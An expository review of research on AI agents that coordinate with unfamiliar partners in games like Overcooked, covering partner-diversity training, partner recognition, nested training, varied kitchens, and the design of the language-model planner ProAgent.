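Training with varied partners is of limited use if the cooperator can't tell them apart. An agent that sees only the current state must respond to it the same way with every partner. If one partner always goes for the dishes, an agent with a memory of what has happened so far can detect this and leave the dishes to her. Strouse and colleagues therefore gave their agents an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, and Yu and colleagues recommend basing the cooperator's choices on the history of the episode.

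An agent with memory can adapt to its partner, but training may not teach it to. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and performs one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, such as action A for 1 and action C for 2.

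If all 24 possible codes are equally likely, a Bob without memory guesses correctly a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average. His best policy is to pass every time, which scores 0. A Bob who remembers the answers can pass the first time he sees each of three actions, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13 out of 16. But early in training, guesses mostly lose points and passing is always safe, so an agent may settle on passing and never discover that it could have learned the code. Ni and colleagues found that a single best response kept up with their own method when the training pool was small, but fell behind as the number of different Alices grew, because it became what they call a static generalist.

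An agent can play safe in similar ways in Overcooked. For example, it can do reasonably well with every partner by keeping to jobs that are fairly useful whoever the partner is, without coordinating closely with any of them.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

Ni and colleagues' remedy is to train several specialists and choose between them during the game. They first sort the practice partners into groups by how well they play together. For two self-play pairs A and B, the similarity is

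s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ]

where A₁ and A₂ are the two members of pair A. The value is 1 if the pairs can swap members without losing anything, and near 0 if the mixed teams achieve nothing. A clustering algorithm uses these values to form the groups and decides how many there should be. In one kitchen it split ten pairs into three groups. Each group then gets its own best response.

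To recognise a stranger's group, Ni and colleagues train networks to predict what a partner intends to do, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. One network is trained on all the partners, and a separate one is trained on each group. The agent starts a game with a randomly chosen policy because it has not yet seen how the partner behaves. As the game goes on, it finds the group network whose predictions have been closest to the general network's so far, and switches to the policy trained for that group. Ni and colleagues describe this as *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others and predict their behaviour. In this system, the predictions are used only to identify the type of partner, and the chosen policy does not use them to plan its next move.

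The researchers tested the method in seven kitchens with ten partners the agent had not met. It matched or beat a single best response in six of the kitchens when the chefs could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. In Counter Circuit, both approaches improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, and the specialists improved more. Replacing the 44 named intentions with the six basic moves made only a small difference, so recognising a partner's type may not require much understanding of the partner's aims. The test partners were also very similar to the practice partners, since the researchers had trained both with randomly altered rewards. A person whose habits fit none of the groups would still be matched with one of the existing specialists.

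*PECAN* uses a coarser classification. It labels the partner as having low, medium or high skill, based on earlier games with that partner, and the cooperator takes the label into account when it acts. The label changes only between episodes, so it can't help with a new partner in the first episode.

### Partners written by a language model

All of these populations contain agents that learned by trial and error, or mixtures and imitations of such agents. *PopGen*, published in October 2026, instead uses a language model to write the partners. The model receives a description of the game and proposes ways of playing it, such as having a chef only carry onions to the pot. It writes about twice as many proposals as needed and estimates how probable each one is, which encourages less obvious ideas. A second request then has the model merge the proposals and keep the best.

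To measure how varied the descriptions are, the researchers convert each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings e₁ to e_K:

D = [2 / (K(K−1))] Σ_{k<ℓ} √( 2(1 − eₖ·e_ℓ) )

The square root is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. It is 0 when they are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles.

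The language model then turns each description into a short Python program that plays the game. A second model watches several episodes and judges whether the program behaves as described. If too few episodes match, another model suggests corrections, and the first model gets up to five attempts at the program. In starting positions not used for these corrections, 66% of episodes matched the description, up from 57% for the first attempts. Because the match is imperfect, D measures how varied the partners are meant to be, which may differ from how varied they are. Each program took about 8 seconds to make, compared with about 48 minutes to train an agent on a reward written by a language model. The programs also followed their descriptions more closely than those agents did.

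The researchers trained cooperators with four of these partners, using MEP's prioritised sampling, and compared them with four other methods in four games. They wrote four new test partners for each game by hand. The table shows each cooperator's average score across all four test partners and its score with the partner it did worst with. Each figure is a mean over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

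| Game | The task | Average: PopGen | Average: best rival | Worst partner: PopGen | Worst partner: best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Mass Rendezvous | Meet at the same one of four landmarks | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 1.56 ± 0.39 (CoMeDi) | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 (CoMeDi) |
| Level-Based Foraging | Collect food, some of which takes two agents to lift | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.04 (self-play population) | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 (FCP) |
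| Predator-Prey | Catch rabbits alone or more valuable stags together | 1.59 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.17 (MEP) | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 (FCP) |
| Overcooked | Make and serve soup in one large room | 120.9 ± 59.3 | 86.3 ± 31.5 (CoMeDi) | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 (CoMeDi) |

PopGen has the highest mean in every column, but its lead is large compared with the differences between runs only in Predator-Prey. Its worst-partner score in Overcooked varies especially widely between runs. Scores there can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 44.6 around a mean of 31.2 means that one or two of the five runs must account for most of the total. CoMeDi's runs were consistently poor, all scoring about 11.

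PopGen's average in Overcooked also depends heavily on one test partner, a chef who fills and starts the pots but never serves. With this partner, PopGen scored 341 and CoMeDi 81. With the two partners that only serve, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each. Without the pot-filler, CoMeDi averages about 88 across the remaining three partners and PopGen about 47.

A separate experiment in the same kitchen tested whether variety itself helps. Each population had eight members with between one and eight different behaviours, and copies filled the remaining places. The result was similar to that of the earlier calculation comparing eight copies with eight different partners. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, and adding more raised it little further. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With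 three or more, the score with the worst partner rose sharply, to as much as 39. However, more variety does not always help. In one experiment in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), the most diverse population produced the worst cooperator.

The rival methods may be able to perform better than they did here. FCP had four seeds instead of the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used, and its partners came from self-play runs in which hardly any agents served soup. With better partners, it might have narrowed the gap.

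The test partners were also simple scripts. A language model asked for distinct styles of play is likely to produce specialists like them, such as a chef who only fills pots or only serves, even though the researchers never showed it the test behaviours. Human players, by contrast, change jobs partway through a game and react to their partner. *PopGen* includes no games with people and acknowledges that a human study would be needed to show that the advantage carries over.

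## Which kinds of diversity help

An agent trained with more varied partners can be a worse cooperator, as happened in the workshop experiment mentioned earlier. That experiment compared five populations in six Overcooked kitchens. Four came from FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP. The researchers built the fifth by *quality-diversity* search, which looks for many different solutions to a problem and keeps the best of each kind.

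The search classified each team by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up, and ingredients put in the pot. Dividing each count into ten ranges gave a grid of 1,000 cells. The search repeatedly altered the last layer of a team's neural networks and kept the new team if its cell was empty or held a lower-scoring team. After 25,000 candidates, the grid held teams that did very different amounts of each job.

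The researchers then trained the same type of cooperator, a network with memory, on each population and tested it with partners it had not trained with. The table shows the results, averaged over the six kitchens. The spread of sub-tasks measures how much the partners differ in how often they do each sub-task, and the spread of skill is the variance of their scores.

| Population | Spread of sub-tasks | Spread of skill | Loss when the partner changes | Score with unfamiliar partners |
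| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The fourth column comes from a test of whether the cooperator keeps track of its partner. The cooperator plays the first half of an episode with practice partner i, and then partner j takes over. If J_ij is the average return of such an episode, the loss is

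Δ_ij = J_ii − J_ij

averaged over all pairs. A cooperator that has formed expectations about its first partner should do worse when a different one takes over, while a cooperator that treats all partners alike should lose nothing. The cooperator trained on the quality-diversity population actually scored higher after a swap. The researchers suggest that it had learned a policy that ignores its partner. Very varied practice partners would then have produced another of Ni and colleagues' static generalists.

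The loss after a swap had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, compared with −0.4 for the spread of sub-tasks and 0.3 for the spread of skill. With only five populations, a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Leaving out the quality-diversity population changes the correlation for sub-tasks from −0.4 to 0.2 and lowers the one for the swap test from 0.7 to 0.4. The swap test is also hard to interpret, because a partner that takes over a half-finished kitchen may be in a situation it never practised, which would lower the score whatever the cooperator had learned.

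The quality-diversity partners were also unusually similar in skill. The other populations included snapshots from different stages of training, and FCP had needed such snapshots to do well, so the lack of less skilled partners may explain some of the poor result. HSP also had an advantage because the test partners came from a similar procedure with randomly weighted rewards. Still, the experiment shows that a population can score highest on a reasonable measure of diversity and train a poor cooperator.

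In *PopGen*, by contrast, adding behaviours improved the cooperator, which also learned to change roles to suit its partner. It took a dish and served when the partner fetched onions, and it fetched onions and cooked when the partner took the dish. The kind of variety may explain the different results. A partner in *PopGen* has a role that leaves a definite job undone, and a teammate can recognise that role within a few steps. A grid of counts can separate partners that pick up four onions from those that pick up five, a distinction of little use to a teammate. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise argues that partners should be suboptimal in structured ways, and creates such partners by blocking some of the game's states. Its cooperators did better with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and in a game with several possible destinations.

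### Access to the partner's history

A cooperator that ignores its partner might be bad at learning from what it has seen. Jing and colleagues tested models designed to do such learning, using *in-context reinforcement learning*. In this method, researchers train a sequence model, usually a transformer like those behind language models, on records of play. The model then receives the history of its current interaction as input and should play better as the history grows, without any change to its weights.

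They tested two such methods. Algorithm Distillation trains a model to imitate records of agents improving from beginner to expert, so that it learns to continue the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's next action from the history. The training data contained about 150 million steps of play with 80 teammates from several population methods, including FCP and CoMeDi. The test teammates were scripts from four families, ranging from one that contributed very little to one that could do most of the work alone. Each teammate kept the same policy for 100 episodes, which gave the models ample time to infer its behavior.

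The returns stayed flat over those episodes. In familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that moved at random both averaged 7.4. In unfamiliar kitchens, the random agent averaged 8.0, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 6.9 and Algorithm Distillation 2.6. Most of the points came from the most capable teammates, which earned between 35 and 40 in four of the six familiar kitchens even when paired with the random agent. With the least capable family of teammates, the two methods mostly scored zero, and in one kitchen they lost 18 and 23 points while the random agent lost none.

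Jing and colleagues tried several remedies. They showed the models the teammate's actions, enlarged the models, replaced the transformer with a recurrent memory, and trained a model to maximise its return instead of imitating. They also lengthened the history from 250 steps to 2,000, and in some tests to 10,000. Longer histories helped a little in some settings, but none of these changes produced clear improvement during play.

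The models had practised with dozens of different teammates and had a record of what the current one was doing, but they still did not adapt. The test was hard, because the agents saw only a small area around themselves and went from learned teammates to scripted ones. A better training method might still succeed with the same data.

### Partners that respond

The teammates in that benchmark had fixed policies, as do the partners in most training populations. Such a partner reacts to the state of the kitchen, but it usually does not infer what its teammate prefers and change its plan to fit. People do this constantly, so an agent that has trained only with fixed partners may wait for a person to choose a recipe while the person waits for the agent to choose.

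Training two adaptive agents together would expose each of them to this kind of behaviour, but it would also let them develop private conventions. Biswas and colleagues designed *NestRL* to avoid that by training in levels:

- Level 0 consists of hand-written scripts, each of which always makes one particular recipe.
- A level-1 agent trains with several frozen level-0 scripts. It doesn't know which one it has, so it must work out the recipe from the script's behaviour and join in.
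- The level-2 agent, which is the final cooperator, trains with frozen level-1 agents. It can learn that its own actions influence what they do.

This is a bounded form of recursive reasoning, in which a level-2 agent learns to work with a partner that is trying to anticipate its teammate. Each agent has a recurrent network that compresses the history into a list of numbers, and its policy uses this list and the current observation, without writing out beliefs about the other agents. Limiting the levels makes the problem manageable. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022, as Biswas and colleagues note, that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games.

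Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training cannot produce signalling conventions if three assumptions hold. First, the level-0 scripts contain no such conventions. Second, each new agent achieves the highest possible average return with at least two partners from the level below, and a single history-dependent policy can play optimally with every one of them. Third, the lower-level partners stay frozen. Because one policy can play optimally with every partner, an agent with the highest possible average return must do so. A signalling convention, as they define it, works only with a partner that shares it. No partner from the level below has one, so the new agent cannot have one either.

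The second assumption is hard to meet, because an agent that doesn't yet know which recipe its partner is making may lose time finding out, and then no single policy is optimal with all the partners. Actual training also falls short of the optimum. The definition covers only habits that are incompatible with every other solution, so the theorem doesn't rule out habits that merely slow cooperation. Success rates fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points when agents with nested training met unfamiliar partners, compared with 81 points for the agents described earlier that had trained alongside their partners.

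#### Two recipe tasks

The researchers tested NestRL in two kitchens. In the simpler one, the pair has 40 steps to make any one of three salads, and every level-1 partner can make all three. The other kitchen is larger and allows 80 steps, with six salads and three types of partner. Each type can make only two of the salads, and different types' salads share no ingredients. The cooperator plays five episodes in a row with the same partner.

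Biswas and colleagues also applied nested training to five existing architectures to separate the effect of the training partners from that of the network. Under *original* training, an agent practises only with level-0 scripts. The table gives success rates with unfamiliar level-1 partners. In the last column, only NestRL had nested training.

| Architecture | How it represents its partner | All recipes possible: original training | All recipes possible: nested training | Only some recipes possible |
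| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACE | Learns to identify its training partners | 56% | 83% | 38% |
| Generalist | Has a general memory and no separate partner model | 53% | 87% | 32% |
| LIAM | Learns to predict the partner's observations and actions | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| LIAMX | Works like LIAM, but keeps its memory between episodes | 35% | 92% | 28% |
| LILI | Summarises the previous episode | 44% | 68% | 36% |
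| NestRL's own | Summarises the history of all episodes so far | 63% | 82% | 77% |

Every architecture did better with nested training in the first task. In paired tests across the ten test partners, the improvement was significant for LIAMX, Generalist, LIAM and NestRL's network. NestRL's network was not the best under nested training, so the advantage seems to come from the practice partners. But the test favours nested training, because the test partners came from the same procedure as the practice partners and differed mainly in their random seeds. The agents with original training succeeded about 95% of the time with the fixed scripts.

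A similar result in a second game makes it less likely that the recipes explain the first result. In this game, two agents had to choose among three types of fruit, stand beside the same piece and pick it up at the same moment. With unfamiliar adaptive partners, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes and the best competing method in 58%.

The second recipe task is the harder test of whether an agent learns about its partner. An agent that always made the same salad could succeed with only one type of partner in three, so at most 33% of the time. The five rivals did little better, scoring between 28% and 41%, while NestRL reached 77%. But the rivals practised only with scripts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A language-model agent with no training in either task did well in the first and poorly in the second.

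#### Leading and probing

Level-1 agents learned to wait. In the first task, they chose a recipe after their scripted partner in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent practised with partners that wait, so it learned to go first, and did so in 79.6% of episodes. When it went first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. Agents with the original training went first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, which led to deadlocks.

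When partners could make only some of the salads, the level-2 agent often picked up one ingredient and held it. The partner picked up an ingredient after a median of 12 steps if its recipes used the agent's ingredient, and 29 steps if they did not. Biswas and colleagues call this *probing*, because the agent can reverse the action and the partner's response shows which salads it can make. After a wrong first choice, the agent switched to the partner's type in 61% of episodes. It succeeded in 21% of the episodes where it switched and in none where it didn't.

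But probing followed by a switch can account for only a small part of the 77% success rate. The agent's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes, so a wrong choice followed by a successful switch happened in only about 1.7% of them (0.13 × 0.61 × 0.21). The agent probably succeeded mostly by choosing well at the start, using the partner's early movements or what it remembered from previous episodes. A failed probe may still have helped in a later episode with the same partner.

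#### NestRL with people

Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two such rounds with PACE, the strongest competing method. They delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate also rose during a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = 0.008). PACE has the same basic network as NestRL plus a mechanism for identifying partners, so the two differed mainly in the partners they were trained with.

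The participants rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.018). They also rated it as more proactive, at 4.24 against 2.92, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.071). With 25 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants were judging whether the agent contributed proactively to the recipe, so even a clear difference would have been little evidence that it was predicting their next move.

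### Many kitchens instead of many partners

An agent can also meet more variety without meeting more partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents in self-play but changed the kitchen from episode to episode. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), looks for the policy with the highest

E_m[ J_m(π, π) ]

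where m is a randomly drawn kitchen and J_m is the expected return there.

A small game illustrates the idea. Two agents on a grid earn points while they stand on two different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "Red goes up, blue goes down" is as good as the reverse, and separate self-play runs may settle on different rules. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves, but only for the positions it has practised.

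When the agents and squares start in random places, a rule like "red goes up" stops working, and the agents need one that depends on where the squares and the other agent are. In many random arrangements, one division of the squares is also clearly quicker than the other, so separately trained agents have the same reason to choose it. Varied arrangements can therefore remove some arbitrary choices. Unlike Other-Play, this doesn't require a designer to list the game's symmetries.

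CEC had never seen the fixed arrangement, but it scored 0.931 there when paired with agents from other training runs. An agent that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. Without a memory, CEC never earned a positive reward in training.

CEC's advantage shrank when more solutions were equally good. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares, so the agents could earn points on either colour and had four good ways to divide the work. CEC's score on the fixed arrangement fell to 0.404, still above FCP's 0.251 and self-play's 0.083. Changing the positions evidently did not settle which colour the agents should choose.

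For Overcooked, CEC trains on kitchens from a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different layouts. The generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the onions, dishes, pots and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. CEC never trained on the original arrangements, but it averaged about 131 points in cross-play on them, more than self-play, FCP or E3T agents that had trained on them. E3T is a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions.

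FCP and E3T agents scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens. Their training was so narrow that moving a few objects was enough to make them fail. The result is weaker evidence that CEC can handle any kitchen, because the test kitchens had the same walls as the training ones. Extra training in a single kitchen improved CEC's cross-play there but made it worse in new kitchens.

When paired with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CEC scored higher than FCP (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T, which had trained in those two kitchens. But the participants rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC had learned to get out of the way, which is useful in almost any kitchen with almost any partner, even when it means delivering less soup.

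Changing the kitchen also exposes the agent to many more states. Gessler and colleagues had already found that seeing more states closes much of the cross-play gap in the original kitchens, so CEC's success there could come largely from better coverage.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues found a task in which varied environments did not prevent conventions. Two agents on a grid earn points only when they both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with CEC handled new goal locations well with a familiar partner, but did worse when the partner came from another training run. A likely reason is that varying the locations removes only conventions that depend on particular locations, and some rules work wherever the goals are. For example, two agents that always choose the goal further to the left will meet every time, as will two that always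 choose the one further to the right, but a mixed pair will not.

Jha and colleagues tried varying both kitchens and partners by combining CEC with E3T's partly random partners. The cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28, and during training the combined method scored about half as much as CEC alone. They attributed the poor results to the extra noise, and suggested that a larger network and longer training might be necessary.

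*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports more success from choosing which partners and kitchens to combine. The partners were frozen copies of the agent from earlier in its own training. For each partner, the method kept a list of the kitchens, out of 6,000 generated layouts, in which the pair scored lowest. It then favoured the partner whose list included the kitchen with the lowest score, and replayed that partner's difficult kitchens more often.

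Earlier curriculum methods choose tasks by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's current one. You et al. used the return itself, which worked better in all five unfamiliar kitchens they tested with a human proxy. One weakness is that a low return may only mean that the onions are far from the pot. Regret avoids this in principle, but nobody knows the best achievable return in a new kitchen, so regret-based methods have to estimate it.

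Zhang and colleagues' method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play* (CECP), first trains several self-play agents, each across many generated kitchens, and freezes them. A cooperator then trains across many kitchens with a population of six of these agents, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training. In the task with two goals, CECP scored about twice as high as CEC when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

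The cooperator also has to predict the next state of the game. An encoder compresses what it has seen so far into a list of numbers, z, and a second network uses z and the cooperator's own action to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximises

J − λ · E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ) ]

where J is the expected return, aₜ is the cooperator's action, and λ sets the weight of the prediction. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so z has to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Removing the prediction clearly lowered the cross-play score.

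After training, the network predicted the movements of both agents and people better than chance. A simple classifier could also identify from z whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The same classifier achieved no comparable result with CEC's memory.

The cooperator's actions also varied with the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot needed one more onion, while a nearer pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, the cooperator usually put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to finish the top pot. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to finish the top pot itself so that at least one soup would start cooking. CECP thus lies between a reactive agent and a proactive one. Predicting the next state shapes its memory, but the policy chooses an action directly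 from that memory and does not plan around an explicit prediction.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 73 people each played 200 steps with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and CEC, although it had never trained in those exact kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The study did not include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the same two kitchens a year earlier, so we can't tell whether CECP would have beaten it.

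CECP produced the best cooperator even though its practice partners were the least diverse by one measure. Zhang and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the agents in each population differed in their choice of action in the same state. The average over the original kitchens was 0.299 for CECP, 0.309 for FCP, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. Differences in action within one kitchen are therefore a poor way to predict which cooperator will do best. The comparison does not show that diverse partners are unhelpful, because the measure leaves out any variety that appears only in other kitchens, and CECP differs from its rivals in other ways.

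### What diversity has to mean

We can make the useful kind of variety more precise by asking how much a cooperator would gain from knowing its partner. Suppose first that it knew which of K partners it had and could use the best response to that partner. Its average return would be

V_known = (1/K) Σₖ max_π J(π, πₖ)

Now suppose it had to play without using anything it learned about the partner during the game. The best it could do would be

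V_same = max_π (1/K) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

where π can react to the current state but not to the partner's past behaviour. The difference, V_known − V_same, is the most that recognising the partner could be worth. It is zero if one way of playing is best with every partner, however different their movements look. It is large for NestRL's three types of partner, because a fixed recipe works with only one of them.

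A large difference between partners gives the cooperator something to gain by adapting, but the partner must also reveal its type early enough for the cooperator to use that information. A chef's role may be obvious after a few steps, but a preference that appears only when the soup is ready comes too late to affect who fetches the onions. Even when the information comes early enough, training may not find a policy that uses it, as happened with the static generalists and the sequence models.

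Two valuable kinds of variety count for little in this calculation. The first is training partners that respond to the cooperator. When every partner can make every salad and is willing to follow, the cooperator can choose any salad and begin, so it gains little from knowing which partner it has. But it needs to have learned that partners respond to what it does, and it can't learn that from fixed scripts that never follow. The second is clumsy partners and rearranged kitchens, which widen the range of situations the cooperator has practised.

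*ProAgent*'s claim that cooperation depends on the diversity of the training partners is therefore too simple if diversity means the number of partners or how different their actions are. The claim is much more plausible if diversity means that the partners require different responses, show early what they need, vary in skill, and include some that adapt to the cooperator. Even then, partners are only one source of the necessary experience, because CEC cooperated with strangers after training only with itself.

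## How ProAgent plans around a teammate

ProAgent's knowledge of teamwork comes from the text its language model learned from and a human-written description of the kitchen, not from practice with partners. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They set its temperature to 0, which makes the model choose the most probable next word, and limited each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. According to the notes to their code, they ran the main experiments between June and August 2023.

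The language model picks a *skill* for its chef, such as fetching an onion, and ordinary code turns that skill into single moves. For each decision, the code gives the model a fixed set of instructions, a short record of recent steps, and a description of the kitchen in words. The model replies with an analysis, a prediction of the teammate's next skill, and a skill for its own chef. If the chosen skill is possible, the code carries it out and stores the result.

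### The knowledge library

The fixed instructions, which Zhang and colleagues call the *knowledge library*, consist of the task, the rules and some demonstrations. The task part tells the model that it controls Player 0, that somebody else controls Player 1, and that the two cannot communicate. It also contains practical advice, for instance that a pot is full when it holds three onions and that a player holding soup must deliver it.

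The rules list the skills and what each one requires.

| Skill | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| `pickup(onion)` | Empty hands |
| `pickup(dish)` | Empty hands and, in one version of the rules, a soup that is cooking or ready |
| `put_onion_in_pot()` | An onion in hand and a pot with room for it |
| `fill_dish_with_soup()` | A dish in hand and a soup that is cooking or ready |
| `deliver_soup()` | Soup in hand |
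| `place_obj_on_counter()` | Something in hand other than soup |

ProAgent also has a skill for waiting up to 20 timesteps, although the task part of the published prompt forbids waiting. The two versions of the rules, one in pseudocode and one in plain English, differ on when a player may fetch a dish.

The demonstrations are short examples of a scene and a good answer. In one, Player 0 holds an onion, Player 1 holds nothing, one pot is empty and the other has one onion. The sample answer predicts that Player 1 will pick up an onion, and has Player 0 put its onion in a pot. Zhang and colleagues treat the demonstrations as optional but strongly recommend them.

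### Turning the kitchen into text

The game stores the kitchen as a grid of symbols. ProAgent's code turns this into a few sentences about what each player is holding and what is in each pot. A separate description gives the coordinates of the dispensers, pots and serving counter.

Zhang and colleagues first tried to avoid this translation. They gave a picture of the kitchen to MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images, but it planned poorly. They also gave GPT-3.5 the grid of symbols, but it could not work out the distances between objects. In the final prompt, they therefore instruct the model to ignore locations, and the code handles all movement.

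This also removes much of the evidence about what a teammate intends. A person who sees another cook turn towards the onions can guess what she is going to fetch, but ProAgent's planner has to rely on what she is holding, what the pots contain and what happened recently. If she is holding an onion, she has already begun a task, and the planner can predict that she will probably put it in a pot. If her hands are empty, the planner has to base its prediction mostly on what the kitchen needs. Both published demonstrations include an empty-handed teammate, and in both the planner's analysis is that he should pick up an onion. This prediction assumes a generally sensible cook, so it will be wrong for a teammate who has learned only to serve.

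### Analysis, prediction and plan

The model has to answer in three labelled lines: its analysis of the scene, the teammate's intention, and its own plan. This is a form of *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. In outline:

(analysis, k̂₁, k₀) = LLM(library, recent memory, text state)

Here k̂₁ is the skill the model expects from its teammate, and k₀ is the skill it chooses for itself. The order matters because each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so the prediction can influence the choice only if it comes first.

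The prediction must be one of the six skills in the table. This makes it easy to check against what the teammate does, but leaves out a lot of behaviour that matters for cooperation. The model can't predict that its teammate will stand still, walk clockwise, or use only the top pot. Carroll and colleagues observed these kinds of habits in self-play agents. Even a correct prediction of `put_onion_in_pot()` doesn't specify which pot the teammate will use.

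Zhang and colleagues wrote three levels of prompt. They told the model to write only a plan at the first level, an analysis and a plan at the second, and an analysis, a prediction and a plan at the third. According to the 2024 AAAI version of their paper, the main experiments used the second level. Most of ProAgent's published scores therefore come from an agent that was not told to state its teammate's intention. The agent may still have anticipated its teammate to some extent, since an analysis can mention what the teammate should do next, as the analyses in the demonstrations do.

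### Checking the plan

Language models sometimes propose impossible actions, such as picking up an onion with a dish already in hand. A module called the *verificator* catches these before the chef moves. When a skill fails an internal check, the model receives the scene and the failed skill, and goes through the skill's requirements one by one to find the one that was not met. It can then check its answer and state a conclusion. The code adds this explanation to the original prompt and asks for a new plan, repeating the process until the model proposes a legal skill.

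In one published example, the agent was holding a dish and planned to pick up an onion. When prompted to find the problem, the model wrongly concluded that the agent's hands were empty and that every requirement was met. It found the mistake only when it checked again. A single line of code could have compared what the agent was holding with the rule for picking up an onion and given the right explanation immediately. Zhang and colleagues later found that one round of questioning was usually enough.

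When prompted for a prediction, the model generates a new one with each new plan. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an indirect way of correcting beliefs about the teammate. But the teammate has done nothing new in the meantime, so a different prediction can only come from the model processing the same evidence again.

### Carrying out the plan

Once a skill passes the check, the *controller* turns it into moves. It uses the path-finding program that comes with Overcooked-AI to search the grid for a route to the right object. To fill a dish from an adjacent pot, for example, the chef turns to face the pot and then interacts with it. Control returns to the language model when the skill finishes.

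Zhang and colleagues changed the controller so that it looks for another route when something blocks the first. If the planner has no clear goal, the controller moves the chef at random, which helps break deadlocks with teammates that expect a particular pattern of movement. Some of ProAgent's ability to adapt therefore comes from ordinary code that reacts to obstacles without inferring what the teammate intends. The trained agents in the comparison have to choose every move themselves.

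Handing control to the code also has a drawback. If the teammate changes her plan while ProAgent is crossing the kitchen, the controller can avoid bumping into her, but the language model can't reconsider the errand until it ends.

### Remembering the teammate

After each decision, ProAgent stores the text state, the analysis, the prediction and the chosen skill. Later prompts can include the K most recent records, or the K records from scenes most similar to the current one. The main experiments used K = 1, or sometimes 0, according to the notes to Zhang and colleagues' code.

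When K is 0, the model receives only the current scene, so the agent can't recall how its teammate behaved the last time the same scene came up. Setting K to 1 adds one earlier step, which may be enough to show that a plan has just failed but is hardly enough to establish that a teammate always serves or never starts a pot. ProAgent can store a longer history, but most of its published results did not depend on one.

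### Correcting a wrong belief

In ProAgent, a *belief* is the stored prediction of the teammate's next skill. ProAgent compares this prediction with what the teammate does and corrects it if they differ. The paper's first version, from August 2023, describes two ways of doing this. The conference version calls this *belief revision* and keeps both the prediction and the actual behaviour.

Suppose ProAgent predicted that its teammate would pick up a dish, but she picked up an onion. The three kinds of record would be:

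| Method | Corrected record | What it keeps | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | `pickup(onion)` | What the teammate did | That ProAgent predicted something else |
| Annotation | `pickup(dish)`, marked as wrong | The mistaken prediction | What she did instead, unless the next scene reveals it |
| Belief revision | Predicted `pickup(dish)`, did `pickup(onion)` | Both | Nothing from this comparison, but the record is longer |

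Replacing a wrong prediction with what the teammate actually did gives the model a clean history of her behaviour, which helps it predict what she will do next. Annotating the prediction can help the model infer why it was wrong. If the history keeps both the prediction and her actual behaviour, the model can detect patterns, for example that it has twice predicted she would fill the pot when she went to serve instead.

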